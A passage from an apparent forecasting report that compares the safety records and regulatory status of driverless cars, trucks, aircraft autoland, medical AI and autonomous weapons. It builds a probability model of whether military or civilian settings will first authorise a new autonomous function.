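The serious-injury figure rests on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few events, the true rate could be almost three times as high, but it would still be about 85 per cent below the human rate. Someone who thought a machine's crash was five times as bad as a person's should therefore still accept the cars on that measure. Deaths are harder to judge because Waymo groups them with serious injuries. Human drivers would probably have been in only five or six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a separate comparison of deaths is only now becoming possible.

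Waymo's cars have had 15 injury crashes at junctions, against 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some are cases in which a human driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

Crash rates also leave out some harms. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anyone. In July 2026 NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop their cars blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to WRKO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Texas had already responded to such incidents by requiring fleets to have a licence and an emergency response plan, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes.

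### Does remote assistance count as supervision?

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and answers. The car can use the advice or reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the agents do not watch cars continuously and cannot steer them. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports, however, that an American team that handles crashes can move a stopped car.

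*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned in February declined to say how often their cars ask for help. Hubbard's reading of California's data now gives a figure for Waymo. Its cars in the state had 161,824 remote assistance stops between July and September, or about one every 205 miles and four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter.

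Remote agents don't supervise the car's braking or steering, because they couldn't prevent a mistake in time. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad, and the agent then has to understand the picture.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but occasionally refer a decision to a remote agent, who can make things worse. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

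Robotaxi fleets also depend on remote staff to keep moving. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many asked an agent to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still and Waymo suspended its service. If only 5 per cent of 3,000 cars ask for help at once, the operator needs 150 agents. No wrong decision hurt anyone in this case, because a car that gets no answer can wait, whereas an attack drone that loses its link cannot.

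Markey's office found that other companies use remote staff differently. Tesla lets them take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. May Mobility reported a worst-case connection delay of half a second, while Tesla and Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, gave no figures. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a crash report with NHTSA classified as a remote operator collision. A forecaster who counts "driverless" miles should therefore check whether remote staff drove some of them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants the regulator to investigate.

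### Tesla, trucks and Chinese robotaxis

Tesla began with human safety monitors in its robotaxis and has been removing them. In August 2026 its Austin fleet seemed to be running without any (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September the company announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo's California cars drive a million miles in about three days.

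Tesla's July announcement claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence, even if "notable" means the same as "reportable" in the IIHS study. Human drivers in that study had about four reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have one or two in 380,000 miles on average, and by luck alone they would have none about a fifth of the time.

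On the same day in September, Tesla started selling rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas most other countries require approval before launch. Hours after the first rides, NHTSA opened an inquiry. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain safety standards didn't apply to a car without manual controls. Zoox had taken the slower route of asking for an exemption, which it got in the summer. The technology writer Karl Bode quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thinks the inquiry probably means the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

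Tesla kept adding cars, but Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had spotted only 518 of them by late November. The Cybercab is hard to judge against the threshold of authorised service, because a carmaker's own certificate is not government permission, although a Texas fleet licence would be.

Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora began commercial deliveries without a driver in Texas in spring 2025 and had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). The cab was not always empty, because a few weeks after the launch Paccar, which builds the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back on board. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive still had no plan to remove people from the cab, as Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports. To get around this,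 Aurora bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that they would run without a "partner-requested observer". By summer 2026 its network had 10 driverless routes, all in the southern United States, according to Aurora (2026).

California issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

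China's largest service, Baidu's Apollo Go, was about as busy as Waymo at the time of its last widely reported figures. It gave 3.1 million rides with nobody in the driver's seat between July and September 2025 and reached 250,000 a week that October. Chinese city governments choose the districts and the number of cars, and remote staff assist the fleets as they do in America. Chinese companies have also expanded abroad, and WeRide won permission for driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. Outsiders know much less about the safety of these cars than about Waymo's, because none of the Chinese companies publishes as detailed a record.

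### Aircraft

Automatic landing in fog dates from the 1960s, but pilots always supervised it. Garmin's emergency system for small aircraft, which American regulators approved in 2020, can land without a pilot's help. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can switch itself on when it detects that the pilot isn't responding or the cabin has lost pressure. It chooses an airport, lands, brakes on the runway and stops the engines.

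Garmin's automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on its way from Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. According to the aircraft's operator, they chose to leave the system engaged because of icing, cloud and mountains, and they monitored it all the way down. People were therefore on the loop, and the system had not yet been used in the situation Garmin designed it for, in which nobody aboard can fly.

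Pilotless cargo flight has a longer history in the military than in civilian aviation. Between 2011 and 2014, the US Marines moved some 2,000 tonnes of supplies around Afghanistan with K-MAX helicopters that flew planned routes without a crew while an operator on the ground watched. Civilian systems are still being certified. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a common small cargo aircraft, for about 12 minutes with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away. The FAA has accepted the company's plan for proving the system safe, an early step in certification. The Marines needed no such approval, and they had a strong reason to hurry because roadside bombs were killing supply convoy drivers.

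China has gone further with passenger flights. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot and no flight controls for passengers. In March 2025 it allowed two companies to sell sightseeing flights on short, fixed routes, with ground staff monitoring every flight. No Western regulator had permitted passenger service without a pilot by then.

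Airbus and others proposed letting one airliner pilot fly alone during the cruise while a second slept, so that airlines could carry three pilots instead of four on the longest routes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might fall asleep or collapse without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch an error. The sleeping pilot, if woken in an emergency, would need time to think clearly. Pilots' unions had campaigned against the idea. American rules require two pilots on every airline flight, so flying with one at the controls there would need a new rule as well as a new cockpit.

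Delivery drones have done best, because they carry no people and weigh little. The usual obstacle is a rule that the operator must be able to see the drone. Rwanda waived it early, and the American company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals there in 2016, with the government as its customer. Zipline passed a million deliveries worldwide in 2024. In the United States, the FAA gave Zipline and Wing, an Alphabet company, individual permission in 2023 to fly without observers along the route, and it proposed a general rule in August 2025. Accidents have had mild consequences so far, with nothing like the collapse of Cruise. When two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025, Amazon stopped flying there for a couple of days.

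### Diagnosis without a doctor

The clearest case of a machine making a medical decision alone is still the test for diabetic eye disease that the FDA approved in 2018. The disease damages the vessels of the retina, often without the patient noticing until sight is failing, and many people with diabetes never get the yearly examination that would catch it. A nurse or assistant photographs both eyes in an ordinary clinic. The software, now called LumineticsCore, then either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year, without a doctor looking at the pictures first.

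Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind the software, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. They set targets in advance, requiring the software to detect at least 85 per cent of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of everyone else. A separate reading centre determined who had more than mild disease by grading wider, more detailed photographs of the same eyes, along with retinal scans. The software did not use these images, and the graders worked without access to its results.

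Complete results were available for 819 people:

| | Software referred the patient | Software cleared the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild disease or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software caught 87 per cent of people with the disease and cleared 90 per cent of the rest, so it met both targets. It was wrong for 25 of the 581 people it cleared (4 per cent) and 65 of the 238 it referred (27 per cent). A wrong referral means an unnecessary trip to a specialist. A missed case may delay treatment by a year, although the next annual test gives another chance to find the disease. Requiring a human examiner would have serious drawbacks, because the realistic alternative for many of these patients was no examination. A trial like this can't show whether using the software reduces blindness.

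Authorised service began quickly, but clinics have been slow to adopt the test for routine use. Several competitors have won clearance since 2020, and Medicare has paid for the test since 2021, yet one analysis of American insurance claims found about 15,000 uses between 2018 and mid-2023, in a country with some 38 million people who have diabetes.

Reading chest X-rays without a doctor is harder, because so many things can be wrong with a chest. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for ChestLink, which reports an X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that the image is normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Danish researchers later tested it on the stored X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients. It wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal images, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Keeping errors that low meant sending most normal X-rays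 to a radiologist too, and it cleared only 120 of 429. It would have taken over about 8 per cent of the work.

Breast screening still relies on doctors. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two. This cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, but at least one radiologist still read every image.

### Insulin, prescriptions and surgery

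Insulin pumps have come closest to routine use. American guidelines now recommend automated insulin delivery as the preferred option for people with type 1 diabetes. Newer pumps also give extra doses to correct high glucose. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, works out every dose itself. The wearer enters a body weight at the start and afterwards only indicates whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller.

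A 13-week trial in 326 people compared the iLet with their usual treatment. Average blood glucose fell, and wearers spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the healthy range. Episodes of low glucose that needed another person's help occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet, against 10.8 with usual treatment. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase in these episodes, which can be fatal.

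Autonomous prescribing is still in trials. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The software asks the patient about symptoms and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software works alone.

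Doctronic supported its application with 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plan agreed with a doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, in which catching the rare patient whose kidneys have begun to fail matters more than handling the typical one. The state suspended its normal rules for a limited experiment, so the pilot doesn't satisfy the model question.

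Surgical robots are much less autonomous than their name suggests. The da Vinci, the most common one, copies the movements of a surgeon who sits at a console a few metres away. Some machines cut bone by themselves, such as one the FDA cleared in 2019 that mills a knee joint to a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon stands by with a stop button. Soft tissue is harder to automate because it stretches, bleeds and slides, while bone can be clamped in place. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had completed 17 steps of a gallbladder removal, including clipping and cutting, on all eight organs it tried, though these came from dead pigs and the robot was slower than a surgeon. No regulator has allowed a robot to do this autonomously on a patient.

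### Why the three settings differ

It is easier to show that an autonomous system is safe when its task is repeated often. The human drivers in the IIHS study had one reportable crash about every 250,000 miles, a distance Waymo's California fleet covers in roughly 16 hours. Airlines have had about one fatal accident per five million flights in recent years. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, an autonomous system would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matches that record. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would take 41 years to complete them. Simulators and analysis can replace part of that evidence, but regulators then have to trust the simulator. The eye test needed only 819 patients because a quarter of them were ill and the target was to detect 85 per cent of cases.

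Progress is even harder to judge for systems used only in rare emergencies. Garmin's emergency landing system had one real use in its first five and a half years, and regulators approved it because the alternative was an aircraft with no pilot.

Liability explains some decisions that safety figures don't. Waymo owns its cars, employs the people who support them and pays for the damage, so one company can decide that the risk is worth taking. Aurora's trucks involve a software maker, a truck manufacturer and a freight company, and the manufacturer put a person back in the cab even though the software maker was ready to go without one. LumineticsCore's maker accepts liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, and Doctronic bought a similar policy for its software. A doctor who signs a report is liable for it, so hospitals have a reason to keep the signature even if the software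 reads as well as the doctor.

A human backup can discourage full autonomy or make it safer to permit. When the backup is already present at little extra cost, like a second pilot or a surgeon beside the operating table, there is less reason for full autonomy because handing over the last decision saves little. Autonomy is safer to permit when the backup can step in later. A robotaxi can pull over and request help, and eye software can refer the patient, but an aircraft at 30,000 feet or a surgical robot halfway through an artery can't stop and wait for a person to decide.

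| Function | Furthest threshold by late 2026 | When the machine is unsure | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Authorised service | Stops and asks remote staff | Mostly the company that runs the fleet |
| Driverless truck | Authorised service on a few routes | Pulls over | Divided between several companies |
| Emergency landing of a small aircraft | Authorised service, one known real use | Nobody aboard may be able to help | Maker and aircraft owner |
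| One pilot in an airliner's cruise | None | Sleeping colleague wakes | Airline |
| Drone delivery out of sight | Authorised service | Returns, lands or alerts an operator | Operator |
| Diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | Authorised service | Refers to a specialist | Developer, by its own undertaking |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | Authorised service in Europe | Leaves the image to a radiologist | Unsettled between hospital and maker |
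| Insulin dosing | Close to routine for type 1 diabetes | Sounds an alarm for the wearer | Maker for faults, wearer for misuse |
| Prescription renewal | Trial in Utah | Passes the case to a doctor | Developer and its insurer |
| Soft-tissue surgery | None on patients | Surgeon takes over | Surgeon and hospital |

Most functions already in authorised service would be on the model question's opening list, so they could not count towards a civilian win. The plausible civilian candidates are those still awaiting authorisation, including prescribing under a permanent law, flying uncrewed cargo aircraft over populated land, and broader diagnosis without a doctor. Prescription renewal looks nearest because it happens millions of times a day, a doctor can take over any doubtful case, and an insurer has already agreed to cover it. One legislature could also turn a pilot programme into standing permission,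 whereas a cargo aircraft needs FAA approval.

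## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Based on past cases alone, the military has about a 45 per cent chance of being first to put a new high-stakes function into authorised service. That figure excludes the prescription software already on trial in Utah, the current slowness of American weapons programmes and the chance of a major war. A forecaster can combine all of these using annual rates. For example, a rate of 0.25 means that a setting crosses the threshold once every four years on average, so it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so in any one year.

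### The formula for a race

Suppose the military crosses the threshold at a constant rate *A* per year and civilians at a constant rate *C*, independently of each other. In a very short time *dt*, the chance that the military crosses is *A* × *dt* and the chance that civilians do is *C* × *dt*. Multiplying together the chances that neither crosses in each short interval gives the chance that neither has crossed after *t* years, which is e^(−(*A* + *C*)*t*).

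For the military to go first at time *t*, nobody can have crossed before then, and the military must cross in the next instant. The probability of that is e^(−(*A* + *C*)*t*) × *A* × *dt*. Adding up this quantity over all times from zero onwards gives the chance that the military is first:

*A* / (*A* + *C*).

The time drops out because the military's chance of crossing first equals its share of the combined rate, whenever the first crossing happens. If the question has a deadline *T* years away, the probability that neither setting crosses by then is e^(−(*A* + *C*)*T*). The military's chance of crossing first before the deadline is then *A* / (*A* + *C*) × (1 − e^(−(*A* + *C*)*T*)).

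### Choosing the rates

The historical count gives a starting point for both rates. The twelve functions entered service over 77 years, or 0.16 a year, but three of them came in the last ten years and the list surely misses some. A combined rate of about 0.35 a year is therefore plausible today. Splitting it 45 to 55 between military and civilian settings gives 0.16 a year for the military and 0.19 for civilians.

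The forecaster then adjusts for approval time and tolerance for error. The historical dates already reflect both, since slow approvals delayed the old weapons too, so the rates should change only where today's candidates differ from past ones. Prescription software is already working under a temporary permission, which might justify raising the civilian rate from 0.19 to 0.25. Shooting down missiles is already on the list of existing military functions, and much of what remains involves telling people and vehicles apart, which might justify cutting the military rate from 0.16 to 0.10.

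A rough check is to multiply the number of serious candidates by each one's chance of approval in a given year. The six American weapons programmes, including the failures, won approval at an average rate of about 6 per cent a year, so a military rate of 0.10 a year implies fewer than two serious candidates. With three civilian candidates (prescribing, uncrewed cargo flight and broader diagnosis), a rate of 0.25 a year implies that each has about an 8 per cent annual chance of approval.

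A candidate belongs in that sum only if its error ratio is below the break-even ratio. An automatic gun that makes five times as many mistakes as its crew would count at the besieged base, where the break-even ratio was 21, but not at the airfield at home, where it was 1.02. War therefore raises the military rate partly because it makes more machines good enough to use.

### An illustrative example

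The figures here are illustrative. The military rate is 0.10 in peace and 0.40 in war, the civilian rate is 0.25 in both, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. As in the model question, the deadline is five years after the question opens.

| | Peace | War | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military first, no deadline | 0.10 / 0.35 = 29% | 0.40 / 0.65 = 62% | 35% |
| Military first by the end of 2031 | 24% | 59% | 31% |
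| Civilian first by the end of 2031 | 59% | 37% | 55% |
| Neither by the end of 2031 | 17% | 4% | 15% |

The combined column adds 80 per cent of the peace figure to 20 per cent of the war figure. Its last three rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

This calculation assumes that either peace or war lasts for the whole race. If short wars came and went, it would be better to average the military rates first, which gives 0.16, and then apply the formula. The military's chance of deploying first would then be 39 per cent instead of 35.

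### Which input matters most

The next table halves and doubles each input in turn, leaving the others as they were and ignoring the deadline.

| Input | Starting value | Military first if halved | Military first if doubled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian rate | 0.25 | 51% | 22% | 29 |
| Military rate in peace | 0.10 | 26% | 48% | 22 |
| Chance of war | 20% | 32% | 42% | 10 |
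| Military rate in war | 0.40 | 32% | 38% | 6 |

The civilian rate matters most because it applies in both peace and war. A forecaster with limited time would therefore learn more by finding out how close Utah is to a permanent law on software that prescribes medication than by studying the latest drone. The military would become more likely than civilian settings to deploy first only if the chance of war reached 65 per cent.

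That conclusion depends on which wars count, however. The 20 per cent might be the chance of a war that puts the United States under pressure, such as one over Taiwan. But the model question accepts permission from any government, and Russia and Ukraine are already at war. A forecaster who therefore sets the chance of war at 100 per cent gets a 62 per cent chance that the military comes first.

Ukraine's record is mild evidence that a rate of 0.40 a year is too high for a permission that outsiders can verify. No government has published permission for drones to hunt people in the roughly two and a half years since the reported test near Bakhmut. If the rate had been 0.40 throughout, the chance of a gap that long would have been about 37 per cent.

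Approval time can also act as a fixed delay. If the military has nothing ready to approve for the first *d* years, its chance of deploying first falls to e^(−*C* × *d*) × *A* / (*A* + *C*), because civilians may deploy during those years. A two-year delay cuts the military's peacetime chance from 29 to 17 per cent, almost as much as halving its rate would.

### Where independence fails

The two settings affect each other. In AFCEA's *Taking the Man Out of Future Unmanned Military Systems*, the computer scientist Ramez Naam predicted that cheaper computing and the spread of civilian drones would help small governments and armed groups catch up with the United States. The Russian drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia computer. Military projects have also influenced civilian ones, since the Pentagon's prize races trained the engineers who built Google's self-driving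 cars.

Shared technology doesn't necessarily change which setting is likely to cross first. If better chips double both rates, the military's share of the total stays the same and the first crossing comes sooner. In the peacetime example, the chance that neither setting crosses by the end of 2031 would fall from 17 to 3 per cent. The odds of crossing first change only when one setting benefits more. If cheap chips doubled the military rate but raised the civilian rate by half, the military's peacetime chance of crossing first would rise from 29 to 35 per cent.

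Civilian technology helps the military more with some functions than with others. In Government Executive's *The Near Future of Military Autonomy Isn’t Robotanks, It's ‘Microservices’*, Robert Sadowski, the chief roboticist at an Army vehicle centre, explains why military vehicles can't simply borrow from driverless cars. Many of those cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light that an enemy can detect. Combat vehicles also stop and start more sharply and have to read rough terrain. Progress in robotaxis may therefore do little for robot tanks, while consumer cameras and chips transfer easily to drones.

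War can also slow civilian deployment by diverting chips, engineers and regulators' attention. If it cut the civilian rate from 0.25 to 0.15, the military's chance of deploying first in a war would rise to 73 per cent and the combined figure to 37 per cent. The combined figure changes little because the example assumes war is unlikely.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, Congress set goals for a third of long-range strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Pentagon missed both. The Navy's X-47B, a test aircraft, did not fly until 2011. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the ground target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army found ground robots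 useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs. Congress set the ground target to push the Pentagon, so a forecaster who read it as a prediction would have expected uncrewed vehicles far too early.

Carmakers made similar mistakes. In 2013 Nissan promised to have several self-driving models ready by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. None of this happened on time. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only by adding those cars to its robotaxi fleet in limited areas (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). But Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, so the promises were roughly right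 about when the first service would start, though years too early about cars for sale.

Forecasts of how much people would use the cars were further off. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research suggesting that shared, self-driving electric cars could account for a quarter of miles driven in the US by 2030. Even in California, Waymo's share of miles would have to grow more than 500-fold in four years to reach a quarter.

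Not every forecast was too early. In 2022, Cory Clothier, an engineering consultant, told Government Executive that driverless trucks on public roads were about five years away. Aurora began driverless deliveries about three years later, so his forecast was slightly late for the first trucks. It may prove about right for whole fleets, because truck makers' caution led to observers returning to some cabs.

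The Pentagon's roadmap for uncrewed systems from 2013 to 2038 is harder to score. It called for more automation, partly because personnel were among the department's largest costs, but it gave no dates for machines to take over particular decisions. Funding was easier to predict, yet the forecast still looks wrong because it extrapolated from a period of cuts. AFCEA reported that officials expected research funding for uncrewed aircraft to dwindle over five years, and funding for uncrewed ships and submarines to fall by about 45 per cent. By fiscal 2019 the defence budget was growing again, with money for autonomous technology, and the request for 2027 included about $54 billion for autonomous warfare.

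In *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2019), Air Force captain Alberto Sigala tried to fill in what such roadmaps left out. Sigala used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Eight drone pilots, acquisition staff and academics listed the missions they expected drones to perform in 20 years and rated the autonomy of each from 1 (none) to 5 (full), with 2 for a human in the loop and 4 for a human on the loop.

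The panel rated the autonomy of current strike missions at 1 or 2 and expected an average of 3.6 in 20 years. It expected reconnaissance to rise from 2.4 to above 4. The pilots gave the lowest ratings throughout, and the panel expected the least autonomy in strikes close to friendly troops, where a mistake would kill those troops. One acquisition specialist expected the rules to change "when adversaries start doing what we are currently unwilling to do".

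Only seven of the 20 years have passed, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The panel's ratings for cargo drones look reasonable, since the Marines' MQ-72C already picks landing sites under supervision. American strike drones still rely mainly on people to choose targets, so most of the change the panel forecast has yet to happen. Sigala warned that eight people may not represent their professions. The panel also considered only the Air Force, so it could not have captured how fast Ukraine and Russia would change.

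Apart from the truck forecast and the shrinking budgets, these predictions were mostly too early. A forecaster who suspects the same bias in both rates should lower both by the same proportion, which leaves the military's share unchanged but makes "neither" more likely. Halving both peacetime rates raises the chance of no crossing by the end of 2031 from 17 to 42 per cent.

### What panels expect of driverless cars

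The best-documented current forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes monthly surveys of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the general public. Respondents forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in driverless vehicles in 2027 and 2030. The share in late 2024 was 0.27 per cent.

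The median expert forecast was 7.3 per cent for 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts expected 20 per cent for 2030 and the public 12 per cent. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, forecast 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030.

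Mayland first checked the question's wording, including what counts as ride-hailing and whether the official definition of a driverless car might change. He then checked the starting figure, which came only from Waymo, and wondered whether Tesla and others would publish enough data to settle the question. Next he looked at how other technologies had spread, usually slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Finally he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. Tesla might turn many existing cars into robotaxis with one software change, or an accident might bring a regulatory backlash.

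Mayland's numbers match a doubling every year from 0.27 per cent. The experts' median implies a tripling every year until 2027 and growth of about 40 per cent a year after that. Waymo's cars drove nearly twice as many miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which fits Mayland's forecast better, although growth in other states may be faster. A single year without growth, perhaps after a serious accident, would halve his figure for 2030 to about 9 per cent.

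Goldman Sachs, McKinsey (*Where to next?*), the World Economic Forum (*Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) and the research firm Berg Insight have published forecasts. Malinga (2026) reports Berg Insight's figures in *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*.

| Forecaster | What is to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 35,000 American robotaxis, with about 8% of the ride-hailing market | 2030 |
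| Experts surveyed by McKinsey | Large-scale robotaxi service worldwide | 2030 |
| World Economic Forum | Large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities | 2035 |
| Berg Insight | 1.53 million robotaxis worldwide, up from 6,500 in 2025 | 2036 |

Goldman's 8 per cent is less than half the expert panel's 20 per cent for the same year. Goldman's figure may be too low, since Waymo alone plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, but McKinsey's experts had pushed most of their dates back by one to two years since its 2023 survey. All these forecasts are about how widely driverless taxis will spread. The model question already lists driverless taxis as an existing function, so the forecasts provide little evidence about when a new civilian function will be permitted.

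### What markets and panels expect of weapons

The Metaculus question on when a G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that need no human in the loop opened in May 2025, and the median forecast was May 2031. An even chance within six years corresponds to a constant annual rate of ln 2 / 6, or about 0.12. If the civilian rate is 0.25, the military has a 32 per cent chance of being first, close to the 35 per cent in the illustrative example.

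The agreement is partly luck, since only 17 people had answered, and the question covers only lethal weapons. The forecasters also expect a slow start. At a steady rate of 0.12, the chance would reach 25 per cent by late 2027, but they put that point in April 2029. This fits with approval taking a minimum time.

Forecasters on the same site doubt that a treaty will slow the United States. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), 48 of them put the chance of an American signature before 2031 at 5 per cent. The forecast for another question listed on that page is an 80 per cent chance that small killer drones will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. Such an attack would not count as a military or civilian first under the model question, because no government would have permitted it.

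Two questions on the online market Manifold show how much wording matters. *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* stood at 66 per cent, while *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* stood at 11 per cent. The drone question is about whether a machine will exist, and its target recognition can be very simple, whereas the strike question requires credible reports that a particular type of AI chose a person and attacked without a human's final command. Ten traders had bet on the drone and five on the strike, so neither price deserves much weight.

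RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* (2021) had a final crowd forecast of 0 per cent in October 2021, but an administrator later voided the question, so it provided no useful answer. A forecast of zero rules out the event entirely. Laplace's rule avoids this error by giving even events that have never happened a probability above zero.

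American practitioners' views support a low rate of military deployment in peacetime. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people, most of whom had worked in the US government, between April and July 2026. Fifty-six per cent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Asked what held back military AI, roughly a quarter of those who answered blamed slow, outdated procurement. One respondent wrote that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure", which suggests officials may accept a drone crash more easily than a cancelled programme.

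### How these forecasts go wrong

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. A forecast about autonomous weapons may well fall into one of those areas.

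Most of the errors in the next table push the forecast in a predictable direction.

| Error | Effect on the forecast date | Effect on the military's chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a goal or a sales promise as a prediction | Too early | Too high if the promise is military, too low if it is civilian |
| Treating a working prototype as a permitted one | Too early | Usually too high, because drones can choose targets before rules let them |
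| Ignoring cancelled programmes | Too early | Too high if more military programmes fail |
| Counting similar missile defences as separate cases | Too early | Too high |
| Leaving out accidents that stop a civilian fleet | Too early | Too low |
| Using peacetime approval times during a war | Too late | Too low |
| Missing secret deployments | Too late | Too low for what happens, but about right for how a judge will rule |
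| Assuming that a new function needs a new machine | Too late | Depends on which setting can update more machines |

The last error could matter more as software improves. Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions wrote their rules for hardware, and that an update could greatly expand a drone's abilities a week after an army buys it. Mayland has a similar worry about Tesla in civilian settings. An update shortens engineering time, but the owner still needs permission to use the new function, so the update cuts approval time only where the rules allow the change.

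Rules of evidence can also make an event officially count later than it happened. The expert panel was asked whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, and its median expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030. Mayland put the chance by 2027 at only 2 per cent because the institute behind the prize waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, so even a correct proof published in 2026 could not count until 2028. Forecasts on the model question need to allow for a similar delay, because a machine may perform a function long before a government document proves that it was allowed to.

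The war rate is the hardest input to check because it is a conditional forecast of what the military would do if a war began. If no war begins, nobody can score it. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional ones. A forecaster can at least publish separate figures for peace and war, and then score the one whose condition occurs.

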